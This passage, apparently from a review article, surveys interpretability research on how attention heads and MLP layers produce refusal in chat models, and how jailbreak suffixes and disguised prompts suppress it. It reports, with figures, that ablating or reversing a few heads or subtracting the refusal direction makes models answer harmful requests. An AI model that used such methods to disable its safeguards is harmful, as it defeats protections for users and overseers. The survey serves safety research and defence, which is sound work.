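Researchers can test whether the attention changes are necessary by undoing them in the aligned model. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) replaced an aligned model's attention parameters with those of its base model and kept everything else. The resulting model was nearly as safe as the aligned model.

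Refusal still relies on attention, since the same researchers found that disabling a few heads made models answer many more harmful requests. Restoring a head's old weights leaves it working, whereas disabling it removes its contribution. Both results make sense if pretraining had already made the important heads useful for refusal, and safety training then changed them little or only in ways that refusal does not depend on. Zhou and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, and also found that many of the same heads mattered to safety in Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b, which different developers fine-tuned from the same pretrained model.

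The MLP transplant by Zong and colleagues produces almost the same hybrid as Zhou and colleagues' experiment, with base attention matrices and aligned MLP matrices. The smaller remaining parts, such as the normalisation parameters and the table that turns tokens into vectors, come from the aligned model in Zhou and colleagues' hybrid and from the base model in the transplant. Zhou and colleagues' hybrid kept nearly all of its safety, while the transplant hybrid refused 61 of 100 prompts that the aligned model had refused. With the Llama pair on SGXSTest, the transplant hybrid refused only 4 of 30.

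The choice of prompts may explain some of the gap. Zong and colleagues excluded every request that the base model already refused, and a hybrid would refuse those most easily. The aligned model might also refuse fewer than all 100 prompts on a second run. But 39 lost refusals seems too many to be due to chance alone, so in some models the attention changes, or the smaller parts, probably contribute. Running both experiments on the same pair of models with the same unfiltered prompts would show how much they contribute.

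Taken together, the two studies still seem best explained by the changed attention parameters playing a weak role in refusal. Putting an aligned model's attention matrices into a base model transfers little refusal, and an aligned model can lose those matrices and still keep most of its refusals, at least in the case that Zhou and colleagues tested.

### Training only the attention weights

Attention parameters can contribute more to safety when they are the only ones trained. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) reduced a model's compliance with jailbreaks from 46% to 7% by training small additions to its attention matrices and leaving its MLP weights unchanged.

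Suresh and colleagues first ran 9,938 jailbreak prompts through Llama 3.1 8B. Another language model graded the replies and judged 4,571 of the prompts successful. The researchers then analysed the residual stream at the last token of each prompt with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a learned set of 65,536. They selected the 100 features most strongly correlated with success. Successful jailbreaks activated an average of 10.2 of these features, compared with 5.3 for unsuccessful ones.

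They averaged the features of the unsuccessful jailbreaks at layer 19. They then trained low-rank adapters, which add a small correction to existing matrices, to move the features of successful jailbreaks closer to that average. The adapters went only into the attention matrices of earlier layers. On 1,988 prompts held out from training, about 90% of the jailbreaks that had worked before failed. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by 0.09%, and the refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones fell from 3.5% to 3.0%, so the model had not started to refuse everything.

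Changing attention parameters is therefore enough to make a model refuse many more disguised requests, but may not be enough to create refusal in the first place. Llama 3.1 8B already refused 54% of these jailbreaks, and the adapters only had to make the layer 19 activations for the rest resemble those for prompts it refused. The layers from there onwards kept their old weights and already turned such activations into refusals. The task was harder for the attention transplant, because its base model had answered every prompt in the test.

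Suresh and colleagues also used an unusual training objective. It specified internal activations rather than the words of a refusal, and only attention weights could change to meet it. The result shows what attention can learn under those conditions, but not where ordinary training makes most of its changes. It also does not show that the adapted heads attended more to the harmful words. The heads could equally have changed what they copied, or attended less to whatever had activated the features linked with success.

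### Refusal in models without safety training

Models already have some of what they need to refuse harmful requests before safety training begins. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *SafeEvo* that pretrained versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B refused 48%, 35% and 16% of harmful requests from one dataset. They then searched each model for a refusal circuit, a small set of components that can produce refusals without the rest of the model.

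The search gave every MLP neuron an on-off switch and left the model's weights fixed. Gradient descent adjusted the switches with three aims: the model should refuse when only the chosen neurons are on, it should answer harmful requests when only those neurons are off, and the set should be as small as possible. In each model, the search selected fewer than 1% of the neurons.

With only those neurons switched on, all three models refused every harmful request in a dataset that the search had not used. A damaged model that refused everything would score the same, so switching those neurons off in an otherwise complete model gives better evidence. Doing so raised attack success on HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests, from 48% to 91% in Llama, from 33% to 89% in Qwen and from 42% to 88% in Mistral. Switching off the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

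Yu and colleagues conclude that pretrained models contain weak refusal circuits, which safety training then develops. This agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding that base models can continue a refusal once it has begun. The presence of these circuits also helps explain why attention played a small role in the transplants, because a pretrained model that refuses some harmful requests must already have attention heads that bring the relevant information together.

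The circuits are not unique, however. Separate searches of the same model found circuits that shared only 26% of their combined neurons. Chance would give less than 1%, but the limited overlap still means that many different sets of neurons can serve the same function. Yu and colleagues also followed a circuit through the early stages of safety training, starting each new search from the previous circuit. The overlap between neighbouring stages fell from 98% to 78%, and circuits from several steps into training shared about 60% of their neurons with the original. Some of this drift may come from the search itself, which can find different circuits even when the model has not changed.

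These results don't rule out a role for attention. Yu and colleagues allowed only MLP neurons into the circuits and kept every attention head working throughout the search and the tests, so a circuit that "refuses on its own" still receives input from the whole attention system. The main analysis by Jain and colleagues also covered only MLP layers. Repeating the search with switches on attention heads as well would show whether the smallest circuits include any heads.

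Yu and colleagues also made models safer by training only the MLP neurons in the circuits, with all attention weights fixed. The adapters of Suresh and colleagues worked with the MLP weights fixed. It therefore appears that training either kind of parameter alone can strengthen refusal, so success with one is weak evidence about which of them ordinary safety fine-tuning relies on.

### From changed weights to changed attention

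Small weight changes can also have wide effects, which makes it hard to assign refusal to a few parameters. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) trained four models with DPO to write less toxic text. This behaviour differs from refusal, but much safety tuning uses the same training objective. According to an earlier explanation, DPO works mainly by reducing the activations of a few "toxic" neurons in the MLP layers. When Yang and colleagues set the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to their post-DPO activations, they reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model.

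The rest of the drop in toxicity came from slight shifts across all the MLP neurons. Between 52% and 58% of the neurons shifted in a way that reduced toxicity and the others in a way that increased it, for a modest net reduction. When Yang and colleagues copied the shifts of all the toxicity-reducing neurons into the original models, toxicity fell about as much as it did under DPO, and more in two of the models. In Mistral-7B, the toxicity score fell from 0.51 to 0.14, compared with 0.19 after DPO.

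Those shifts need not start in the MLP weights. A simple MLP neuron has the activation

$$m=\phi(k\cdot x)$$

where $x$ is the vector it reads from the residual stream, $k$ is the neuron's own input weights and $\phi$ is the non-linear function. Training can alter $m$ by changing $k$, or by changing any earlier component that contributes to $x$, including an attention head. The vectors that the neurons write to the residual stream hardly changed under DPO, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 before and after. Copying activations shows that the MLP layers transmit the effect, but it can't show which weights produced it.

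The hybrid that Zhou and colleagues built had the base model's attention matrices, but its heads may still have computed different attention weights, because changes to MLP layers can also alter attention. The hybrid's safety is evidence against the idea that refusal depends on changed attention matrices, but it doesn't show whether safety fine-tuning makes heads attend more to harmful words.

There is little direct evidence on that point. The closest comparison, by Chen and colleagues, used safety classifiers rather than models that refuse requests. A useful next step would be to measure attention to the harmful words in the base, aligned and hybrid models, using the same prompts. If attention rose equally in the aligned and hybrid models, changes outside the attention matrices would be enough to explain the increase. If it rose only in the aligned model but the hybrid still refused, the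 increase would not be necessary for refusal.

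## What attention heads contribute to refusal

Higher attention to harmful words would strengthen refusal only if the heads copied information from those words that made the model more likely to refuse. Researchers measure this by projecting a head's output onto the refusal direction, which shows how far the head pushes the residual stream towards refusal.

### Splitting a head's push by token

Let $\hat r$ be a vector of length 1 along the refusal direction. A head's output is a sum over tokens, so its projection is one too:

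$$h_i\cdot\hat r=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,u_j,\qquad u_j=(x_jW_VW_O)\cdot\hat r$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight on token $j$, and $u_j$ is how far the vector copied from that token points towards refusal. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses a formula of this form to trace other features through attention heads, replacing $\hat r$ with the feature's vector.

Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its weight to a chat-template token with $u=0.1$, 0.2 to "break" with $u=5$, 0.1 to "house" with $u=2$ and 0.1 to "How" with $u=-1$. The contributions are 0.06, 1.0, 0.2 and −0.1, which add up to 1.16. Unlike the length of a value vector, the projection can be negative. *Contribution Weights* (2026), which projects onto the head's own output instead of a refusal direction, notes that a token can reinforce the output, oppose it or do neither, depending on the direction of its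 value vector.

The formula can also separate two effects of safety fine-tuning. If a token has weight $a$ and value contribution $u$ in the base model, and $a'$ and $u'$ in the aligned model, its contribution changes by

$$a'u'-au=(a'-a)\,u+a\,(u'-u)+(a'-a)(u'-u)$$

The first term comes from the change in where the head attends, the second from the change in what it copies, and the third from both changing together. The comparison requires the same $\hat r$ for both models.

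Arditi and colleagues ranked the heads of one small chat model by this kind of projection. The eight heads that pushed hardest towards refusal on harmful requests normally attended to the request itself. But a head might push equally hard on harmless requests, so Siu and colleagues subtracted the average output on harmless prompts before projecting. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ranked heads by the size of the projection regardless of sign, so a head that pushed hard against refusal could also rank highly.

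### What a projection misses

A head can also contribute to refusal by affecting later components. Frank ranked the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B by their direct effect on whether the model's next word would begin a refusal or an answer. The middle head whose removal weakened later heads ranked 149th on a first set of prompts and 292nd on a larger set, and contributed less than 1% of the total. But when Frank measured outputs partway through the network, along a direction that separates sensitive prompts from ordinary ones, it ranked second among all heads up to that layer.

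Where in the network each study measured refusal also helps explain why two studies seem to disagree about attention as a whole. Siu and colleagues measured the refusal direction around the middle of the network and found that attention layers made the largest individual contributions. Weng and colleagues measured how far each layer's output moved the model's provisional next-word prediction towards refusal words, on harmful prompts compared with harmless ones. By that measure, MLP layers contributed more than attention layers in all 18 post-trained models. About 64% of the MLP layers' positive contribution came from the last quarter of the network. In total, attention layers pushed against refusal about 1.2 times as strongly as they pushed towards it. Both studies' results make sense if attention helps build the refusal direction in the middle layers and later MLP layers turn it into the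 words of a refusal.

### Two ways to neutralise a head

Zhou and colleagues tested individual heads by ablation. Neutralising the most influential head for each request raised average attack success across three collections of harmful requests from 0.04 to 0.64 in Llama-2-7b-chat and from 0.27 to 0.55 in Vicuna-7b. Neutralising a single head chosen for a whole collection also raised attack success in Llama-2, by about 0.6 on the two collections where they tried it.

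Two details of the set-up probably make the effect look larger than it would be in ordinary use. The prompts had a plain question-and-answer format, and when Zhou and colleagues used the model's official chat template instead, attack success rose from 0 to just over 0.3. They also counted a reply as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases and was neither very short nor repetitive, so an irrelevant reply could count.

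These results come from making the head's attention uniform. Shrinking the query or key matrix almost to zero also shrinks the attention scores almost to zero, so softmax gives every visible token the same weight. Zhou and colleagues compared this with shrinking the value matrix, which leaves the attention weights unchanged but reduces the head's output almost to zero. The table gives the average increase in attack success when they ablated between one and five heads. The first figure in each cell is for MaliciousInstruct and the second is for JailbreakBench.

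| Model | Heads chosen for | Uniform attention | Shrunken values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Whole dataset | +0.68 / +0.63 | +0.02 / 0.00 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Each request | +0.46 / +0.50 | +0.22 / +0.30 |
| Vicuna-7b | Whole dataset | +0.11 / +0.33 | +0.13 / +0.08 |
| Vicuna-7b | Each request | +0.20 / +0.33 | +0.15 / +0.10 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that these heads support safety mainly by extracting crucial information from the prompt, which would mean that where a head attends matters more than what it copies. The first row fits this conclusion well, but the other rows are less clear. In Vicuna, shrinking the values of heads chosen for the whole MaliciousInstruct dataset did slightly more damage than making their attention uniform.

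### Why uniform attention does more damage

Both ablations stop a head from picking out the harmful words. They differ in what the head writes afterwards. With shrunken values it writes almost nothing, and with uniform attention it writes the average of everything it could have copied:

$$h_i^{\text{uniform}}=\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j\le i}x_jW_VW_O$$

If losing the information a head selects were enough to break refusal, shrinking that head's values should break it too. Uniform attention makes the head output the average of its value vectors, so any extra damage has to come from that average.

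In a 20-token prompt, a head might split its weight equally between a harmful word with $u=4$ and a template token with $u=0$, giving no weight to the other 18 tokens, which have $u=-1$. Its normal push towards refusal is then $(4+0)/2=2$. Shrinking the values reduces this to 0, but uniform attention changes it to $(4+0-18)/20=-0.7$, so the head pushes against refusal. The average vector could also disrupt later layers in other ways.

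Other components can also make up for a missing output. Siu and colleagues found signs of this redundancy when they removed the refusal direction from the outputs of attention and MLP layers. Removing it from only 28–48% of the layers before the point of measurement produced 88–101% of the full effect on attack success. In two of the four models, removing it from only the remaining layers still gave attack success of 18% and 35%, so those layers also carried some of the signal. Zhou and colleagues themselves suggest that redundancy may hide the importance of some heads when those heads' values are reduced.

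The results for different numbers of heads support this. Shrinking the values of one head chosen for each request in Llama-2 raised attack success by only 0.07 on MaliciousInstruct and 0.03 on JailbreakBench. Doing the same to five heads raised it by 0.28 and 0.44. Making attention uniform had most of its effect with the first head, and changing more heads did not consistently increase that effect. These results would make sense if the remaining heads can make up for one missing output but not for several, while a single wrong output is enough to cause disruption.

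The ten heads that ranked highest under one ablation were mostly different from the top ten under the other, so some of the gap may come from differences between heads. But shrinking values had almost no effect even on the heads that ranked highest for it across a dataset, so it would probably do little to the others. Applying both ablations to the same heads, and then adding the average vector back after shrinking the values, would settle the question.

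Even if the average vector causes most of the damage, the experiment is still relevant to disguised requests. Surrounding text changes the mixture in a head's output rather than deleting the output, and uniform attention is an extreme form of this dilution. The result shows that badly misdirected attention in one head can be enough to break refusal in Llama-2, but not that a real disguise misdirects attention that badly or that refusal breaks because the head attends less to the harmful words.

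### Realistic replacements and larger groups

Frank used a gentler intervention, replacing a head's output on a sensitive prompt with its output on a closely matched ordinary prompt. Because the head produces the replacement itself, the swap is less likely to disturb the network in unusual ways. The model is more likely to give the ordinary prompt's answer when it sees the ordinary prompt than when it sees the sensitive one, and Frank measured how much the swap narrowed this gap. The head with the strongest evidence of triggering refusal accounted for 1.1% of the gap in Qwen3-8B, 3.4% in Phi-4-mini and 8.5% in Gemma-2-2B. Zhou and colleagues used different models, and a shift in likelihood doesn't necessarily mean the model stops refusing, but the small effects suggest that tests using uniform attention overstate how much refusal usually depends on one head.

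Groups of heads matter more than individual heads. In a test on Phi-4-mini, people judged whether each reply was a refusal without knowing which intervention had produced it.

| Heads ablated in Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| One | 32 |
| Five in one layer | 30 |
| Seven in another layer | 30 |
| Ten across several layers | 8 |
| Twenty-six across several layers | 14 |

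Intervening on the group of ten heads weakened refusal more than intervening on the group of 26, so the choice of heads mattered as well as their number. Refusal in this model seems to depend on a limited set of heads spread over several layers, with enough redundancy to survive the loss of any one of them. Refusal was even more robust in Gemma-2-2B, which refused 29 of 30 prompts after a similar intervention on a group of heads.

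Huang and colleagues found that harmful replies became much more common when they silenced a moderate number of heads. In one example, after they silenced 50 of its 1,024 heads, Llama-3-8B began to answer a request it had previously refused. The highest-ranked heads in Llama-2 were largely the same from one harmful prompt to the next.

The results become hard to interpret when many heads are silenced. When Huang and colleagues silenced 100 heads in Qwen-7B, the model replied that it was not sure what the user meant 4% of the time. With 200 heads silenced, this rose to 46%. Such replies don't comply with the request, but they don't show that the model has recovered the ability to refuse.

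### Heads that favour continuing the text

Some heads make refusal less likely. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a type of jailbreak that exploits a model's tendency to continue whatever text it has been given. They identified heads that strongly affected the outcome and set their outputs to zero. They classed a head as a safety head if attack success rose and as a continuation head if it fell. The table gives attack success in Llama-2-7B-Chat with three heads of each kind zeroed.

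| Collection | No ablation | Safety heads | Continuation heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 34.0% | 11.2% | 15.6% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 38.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 75.0% | 44.0% | 58.0% |

The direction of these effects partly follows from how Deng and colleagues defined the two kinds of head. The stronger evidence is that zeroing random heads made almost no difference, that the effects generally grew as they zeroed more heads, and that amplifying the heads had the opposite effect to zeroing them. Amplifying three safety heads lowered attack success on AdvBench from 16% to 4%, and amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 64%. The contrast between safety and continuation heads can also be used to steer a model towards refusal while it runs.

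Zeroing one safety head raised attack success by 2 to 8 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues got a similarly small effect in the same model when they shrank one head's values, although they used plain requests. Both results support the view that removing one head's output does limited damage. The continuation heads also explain only part of the jailbreak, since most of the attacks on each collection still worked without three of those heads.

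Safety heads can also have different functions in different models. Deng and colleagues asked the models to judge whether each request was illegal or harmful, so a model that recognised harm should answer "yes" instead of refusing. With its safety heads removed, Llama-2 identified 51.5% of the harmful AdvBench requests, down from 89.0%. In Qwen2.5-7B, removal left the figure at 97.1%, while strong amplification lowered it to 44.6%. Deng and colleagues infer that these heads mainly help Llama-2 recognise harm and mainly help Qwen2.5 refuse. The Llama-2 evidence is fairly direct, but the Qwen2.5 result is harder to interpret because other heads could have compensated for the missing ones and strong amplification can make a model's answers worse in general.

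Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, show a similar opposition between heads. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identifies heads in these models that suppress refusal, and reports that ablating as few as 3% of them reduced the rate of harmful outputs to below 10%. The effect of attention on refusal therefore depends on the balance between heads, and a disguised request could succeed by strengthening the heads that suppress refusal, even if attention to the harmful words stays the same.

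Deng and colleagues attribute the tendency to continue text to pretraining and the opposing safety behaviour to alignment training. That is plausible, but they tested only aligned models, so their ablations show what the heads do now without showing when the heads learned to do it. The models also all had about 7 billion parameters, and the tests covered only one type of attack.

### How a head can matter without changing much

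As the swap of attention parameters suggested, a head can be necessary for refusal even if safety fine-tuning barely changed it. Suppose that during pretraining a head learns to copy information about crime to the end of the prompt, because this helps predict the text that follows. Safety fine-tuning then changes later MLP layers so that the same information leads to a refusal. Ablating the head removes that information from both the base model and the aligned model, but only the aligned model loses the refusals that fine-tuning made dependent on it.

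The overlap in important heads between Llama-2-7b-chat and its relative Vicuna-7b supports the same conclusion. Zhou and colleagues ranked each model's heads by how much ablating them changed the model's internal representation of harmful requests, and the top ten overlapped substantially under either type of ablation. Two random sets of ten heads out of 1,024 would share only 0.1 heads on average, so the overlap is unlikely to be due to chance.

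Pretraining is probably the main reason both models rely on the same heads. The shared heads might instead be important for every kind of prompt, since the ranking used only harmful ones, but ablating the safety heads in Llama-2 had little effect on five general tests of language understanding and reasoning. Similar fine-tuning could also explain the overlap, but that fits less well with how little Llama-2 lost when its old attention parameters were restored.

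Weng and colleagues' wider comparison of base and post-trained models supports this division of labour. Post-training increased the MLP layers' net contribution to refusal words in all 18 pairs, but the attention layers' in only 12. In every pair, the attention layers' positive contributions still became more specific to refusal words, compared with similar sets of unrelated words, though changes in earlier MLP layers could have caused this.

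Pretraining probably supplies more of a model's information about harm than of its decision to refuse. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes the internal signal that controls refusal as largely a product of post-training. The signal's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with that of its weak precursor, about twice the level expected by chance (1 would mean the same direction and 0 an unrelated one). Yu and colleagues found weak refusal circuits in pretrained models, so some link between harm and refusal existed before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning seems to have built most of it.

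## What surrounding text does to attention

Several small chat models give a disguised request less attention than a plain one, as the reversal claim predicts. It is much less clear that this is why they answer it. Surrounding text also gives attention heads new material to copy, and some of that material works against refusal.

### How far attention falls

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured how much attention a request loses inside a disguise. For each head, they added up the attention weight that the last token of the prompt gives to the words of the request. They then divided this total by the head's total for the same request on its own:

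$$\text{attention rate}=\frac{p_{\text{with surrounding text}}}{p_{\text{without surrounding text}}}$$

A rate of 0.5 means that the head gives the request half as much weight as it did before.

The attack they studied most closely adds a fixed-length string of text after the request and revises the string step by step. In Gemma2-9B, the median attention rate across all heads fell from about 0.8 at the start of the attack to about 0.3 at the end. It also fell sharply in three other models of similar size.

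Length might explain the initial 0.8, but it can't explain the later fall. Let $Z$ be the sum of the exponentiated scores in the prompt without the added text, and $M$ the sum for the added text. If nothing else changes, the attention rate is

$$\frac{Z}{Z+M}$$

A rate of 0.8 requires $M=0.25Z$, and a rate of 0.3 requires $M=2.3Z$. For a head at the median, the exponentiated scores of the added text would have to grow about ninefold, which means adding 2.2 to each score. A changed query at the end of the prompt could instead cause some of the fall by lowering the request's own scores.

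Hu and colleagues also replaced part of the surrounding text with a placeholder in three types of finished disguise. The more of that text they kept, the lower the attention rate and the higher the attack success.

These results are correlational, although the same researchers used them to build a defence called attention sharpening. The median covers every head in the model, and most heads probably have little to do with refusal. A fall from 0.01 to 0.003 also gives the same ratio as a fall from 0.6 to 0.18, though a head that gave the request 0.01 of its weight was probably copying little from it. The comparison includes no base models, so it can't show whether the lost attention is related to safety fine-tuning.

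Attention can also fall without the model answering. In a later test with largely the same set-up, the attack got Llama-3.1-8B to answer only 11% of requests, although attention had fallen in that model too. If Hu and colleagues measured attention on all 100 of their requests, as their description suggests, the model still refused most of the requests where attention fell.

### Effective text and random text

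Arditi and colleagues studied the eight attention heads in Qwen 1.8B Chat that wrote most strongly to the refusal direction. They ran each of 128 harmful instructions by itself, with an effective adversarial suffix, and with random text of the same length. With random text, the refusal direction stayed strong at the end of the prompt. With the effective suffix, it fell to about the level seen for harmless instructions. The eight heads also wrote much less to the refusal direction, and their attention moved from the instruction to the suffix.

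The random-text result rules out length as the explanation. It favours Wang and colleagues' version of the dilution hypothesis over the plain one, as their own results do.

The result is also evidence about cause. A suffix comes after the instruction, so it can't alter the instruction's value vectors and can change the instruction's contribution to each head only through the attention weights. If the heads' normal push towards refusal came from the instruction, losing attention must have reduced it. The suffix may have weakened the heads further through its own value vectors. Arditi and colleagues did not separate the two effects or restore the lost attention to see whether refusal returned, and they caution that they studied one model and one suffix.

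A much larger collection of suffixes gives a similar picture. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied more than 1,000 of them, mainly in Gemma2-2B. Some worked on only a few harmful requests, while the most general worked on between 20% and 60% of those tested. To compare them, the researchers used a dominance score. Let $y$ be the total output of an attention layer at the last chat-template token, and $y_T$ the part that comes from a group of tokens $T$. The group's dominance is

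$$D_T=\frac{y_T\cdot y}{y\cdot y}$$

and the scores of all the groups sum to 1. Unlike the attention rate, the score takes value vectors into account.

In the upper half of the network, these suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other added text, such as random words, irrelevant facts and handwritten attempts to make the model comply. When an attack succeeded, the request itself contributed very little. Suffixes that were more general also tended to be more dominant, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in the layer where the link was strongest. Ben-Tov and colleagues chose that layer using separate requests, which makes a lucky choice of layer less likely. The link persisted among prompts that the model refused, so high dominance isn't just a by-product of the model having decided to answer, and it clearly isn't enough to make the model answer.

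They then tested causation by stopping the chat-template tokens from attending to the suffix, and nearly every attack that had succeeded now failed. Part of this result was inevitable, because attention is the only way a suffix can affect later positions in a transformer. But stopping the words of the reply from attending to the suffix defeated the attack only occasionally, which is more informative because it shows that most of the suffix's influence goes through the template tokens. In a second test, they copied the attention outputs at those tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, which made most of the failed attacks succeed.

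Neither intervention isolates the effect of the request losing attention. Blocking the suffix removes what the heads copied from it and also returns its attention weight to the remaining tokens, including the request. Copying the attention outputs also transfers both changes. A defence from Ben-Tov and colleagues comes closer to separating them, because it shrinks the largest contributions from the prompt without giving their weight to other tokens. It still blocks most of these attacks, which suggests that the material copied from the suffix matters apart from any attention the request loses.

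### Dilution and opposition

Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its weight to a request whose value contribution along the refusal direction is +2, and the other tokens contribute nothing. The head's push towards refusal is $0.6\times2=1.2$. If surrounding text cuts the weight on the request to 0.2 and also contributes nothing, the push falls to 0.4. This is dilution, and it can weaken the push but never reverse it. If the tokens that hold the other 0.8 of the weight have a value contribution of −1, the total becomes

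$$0.2\times2+0.8\times(-1)=-0.4$$

and the head now pushes against refusal. The extra loss comes from opposition, meaning that the head copies something from the surrounding text that points away from refusal.

| Weight on request | Value contribution of other tokens | Attention rate | Push towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | −1 | 0.33 | −0.4 |
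| 0.2 | +1 | 0.33 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | −3 | 1.00 | 0.0 |

A head with an attention rate of 0.33 may have a weakened push, a reversed push or an unchanged one. A head can also lose all of its push while its attention to the request stays the same, as in the last row. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what each part of the prompt contributes.

### Heads that disguises suppress or strengthen

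Yin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of this kind. They started from about 10,000 attack prompts for Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B and kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the disguised one, which left 176 pairs for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2. In the layers up to the one where they had extracted the refusal direction, they measured how far each attention head pushed towards refusal on harmless prompts, plain harmful requests and disguised harmful requests.

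They looked for heads that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts, then sorted these by how their response changed when the harmful request was disguised. In Llama-3, 80 of the 416 heads they analysed responded to harm and changed little when the request was disguised. Another 21 were suppressed, meaning they pushed less towards refusal, and 17 were strengthened, meaning they pushed more. The paper calls these two groups "adversarially compromised heads" and "safety-aligned heads". The corresponding counts for Llama-2 were 43, 20 and 19. Most of the suppressed heads were in the earliest layers, and the strengthened heads were mainly in the middle layers.

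The groups don't have sharp boundaries. Yin and colleagues counted two distributions as different if they overlapped by less than half. Raising that limit from 0.5 to 0.6 at least doubled the number of suppressed and strengthened heads in both models. Heads probably vary continuously in how they respond to a disguise, with these groups at either end.

The researchers tested whether the suppressed heads could cause a model to answer plain harmful requests, which the models almost always refused. They translated the refusal direction into each head's own coordinates and subtracted a multiple of it from that head's output at the end of the prompt. The table shows the resulting attack success.

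| Model | Eight suppressed heads | All suppressed heads | Same number of random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 99.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 81.6% | 83.7% | 10.2% |

The gap between suppressed and random heads is very large, and in Yin and colleagues' examples the models' replies mostly stayed coherent and on topic. But the control could have been stricter. Suppressed heads are mostly in early layers, where a change can affect more of the network, so random heads from the same layers would be a better comparison. The length of the subtracted vector can also vary between heads, so some random heads may have been changed less.

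The intervention makes the heads' output oppose refusal without changing their attention to the request. This opposition probably explains why it does so much more damage than silencing a few heads did in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. The result shows that reversing the output of a small number of heads can stop a model refusing, but not that a lack of attention to the request would have the same effect.

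### Which words cause the change

To find out what changes these heads in real attacks, Yin and colleagues divided each head's output among the tokens of the disguised prompt. The contribution of token $k$ is

$$z_k=a_k\,\frac{u_k-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $a_k$ and $u_k$ are the token's attention weight and value contribution, as in the earlier formula for a head's push. The mean and standard deviation of the head's push on harmless prompts are $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Because the attention weights sum to 1, the contributions add up to the head's whole push, measured in standard deviations from its average on harmless prompts.

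The words of the harmful request contributed about equally to the suppressed and strengthened heads, with medians within ±0.15. But the surrounding text contributed a median of about −1.5 in the suppressed heads and about +1.5 in the strengthened ones.

Some of this follows from how the researchers defined the groups. A head counts as suppressed only if its push falls under attack, so something in the disguised prompt had to account for the fall. But the request's own words contributed no less to suppressed heads than to strengthened ones, and the definition didn't guarantee that.

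Dilution alone also cannot explain the negative contribution. Text that the head processed like an ordinary harmless prompt would contribute zero however much attention it took, so it could lower the head's push towards refusal to the harmless average but no further. A contribution of −1.5 pulls the head below that average, so what the head copied from the attack text must have favoured refusal less than ordinary harmless text does. This is opposition relative to a harmless baseline. If the head normally pushes a little towards refusal on harmless prompts, text can score below zero without pointing directly away from refusal.

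Dilution may still contribute. If the request's words contribute almost nothing to suppressed heads in a disguised prompt, they may have contributed more in the plain version, where they had a larger share of the attention. The comparison between head types covers only disguised prompts, so it can't show how much of that contribution was lost. Repeating it with the same requests in plain form would let researchers separate the effect of lost attention from that of opposition.

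The strengthened heads push towards refusal more strongly under attack, perhaps because disguises often contain suspicious wording of their own. This is hard to reconcile with any account in which surrounding text simply hides the request. These heads also help explain why signals of harm persist in the middle layers when an attack succeeds. The average strength of those signals fell from 0.397 for plain harmful requests to 0.222 for disguised ones in Llama-2, and from 0.0086 to 0.0062 in Llama-3, so more than half of it remained in both models.

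When Yin and colleagues suppressed the strengthened heads as well, the remaining strength fell by 18% in Llama-2 and 14% in Llama-3. They call this a substantial reduction, but most of the remaining strength came from elsewhere. Their measure ignores sign, so it counts activity against refusal the same as activity towards it. It shows that the middle layers still respond to a disguised request, but not that all of the remaining activity favours refusal. The researchers have built a detector that uses such responses.

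The analysis also leaves out MLP layers, which carry much of the refusal signal in other studies, and it traces a direction from the middle of the network back to early heads, treating everything in between as linear. The few attacks that beat these models may be unusual too. Still, the analysis is the best available evidence on dilution and opposition, and it suggests that the content of the surrounding text strongly affects the heads that disguises suppress.

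### Attention to chat-template tokens

At the last token of the prompt, aligned models often seem to attend less to a request when it is harmful, whereas the attention explanation also assumes that they attend closely to harmful words before refusing. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared harmful and harmless requests of equal length in six aligned models and measured the total attention from the last token to the request and to the chat-template tokens after it. On harmful requests, many heads gave less weight to the request and more to the template. In one Llama-3 head, the last token attended to "tea" in a harmless question about green tea, but to the template word "assistant" in a question about evading plagiarism checks.

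This need not lose any information, because template tokens come after the request. Heads in earlier layers can copy information about the request to the template positions, and later heads can read it from there. To see which source mattered more, Leong and colleagues replaced value vectors from a harmful prompt with those from a harmless one, either at the request or at the template tokens. They left the last token's own value vectors alone and measured how far its final residual stream moved towards compliance. Replacing the template vectors in a small number of heads had a large effect. Replacing the request's vectors had a much smaller effect, and in most models a clear gap remained even when they replaced them in hundreds of heads.

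The comparison covers only the direct path from each region to the last token. When the researchers replaced the request's vectors, the template tokens still held information already taken from the harmful request. The small effect therefore means only that the last token gets most of its information indirectly, through the template tokens, not that the request is unimportant. This agrees with Frank's finding that later heads in Qwen3-8B attended mostly to formatting and position tokens.

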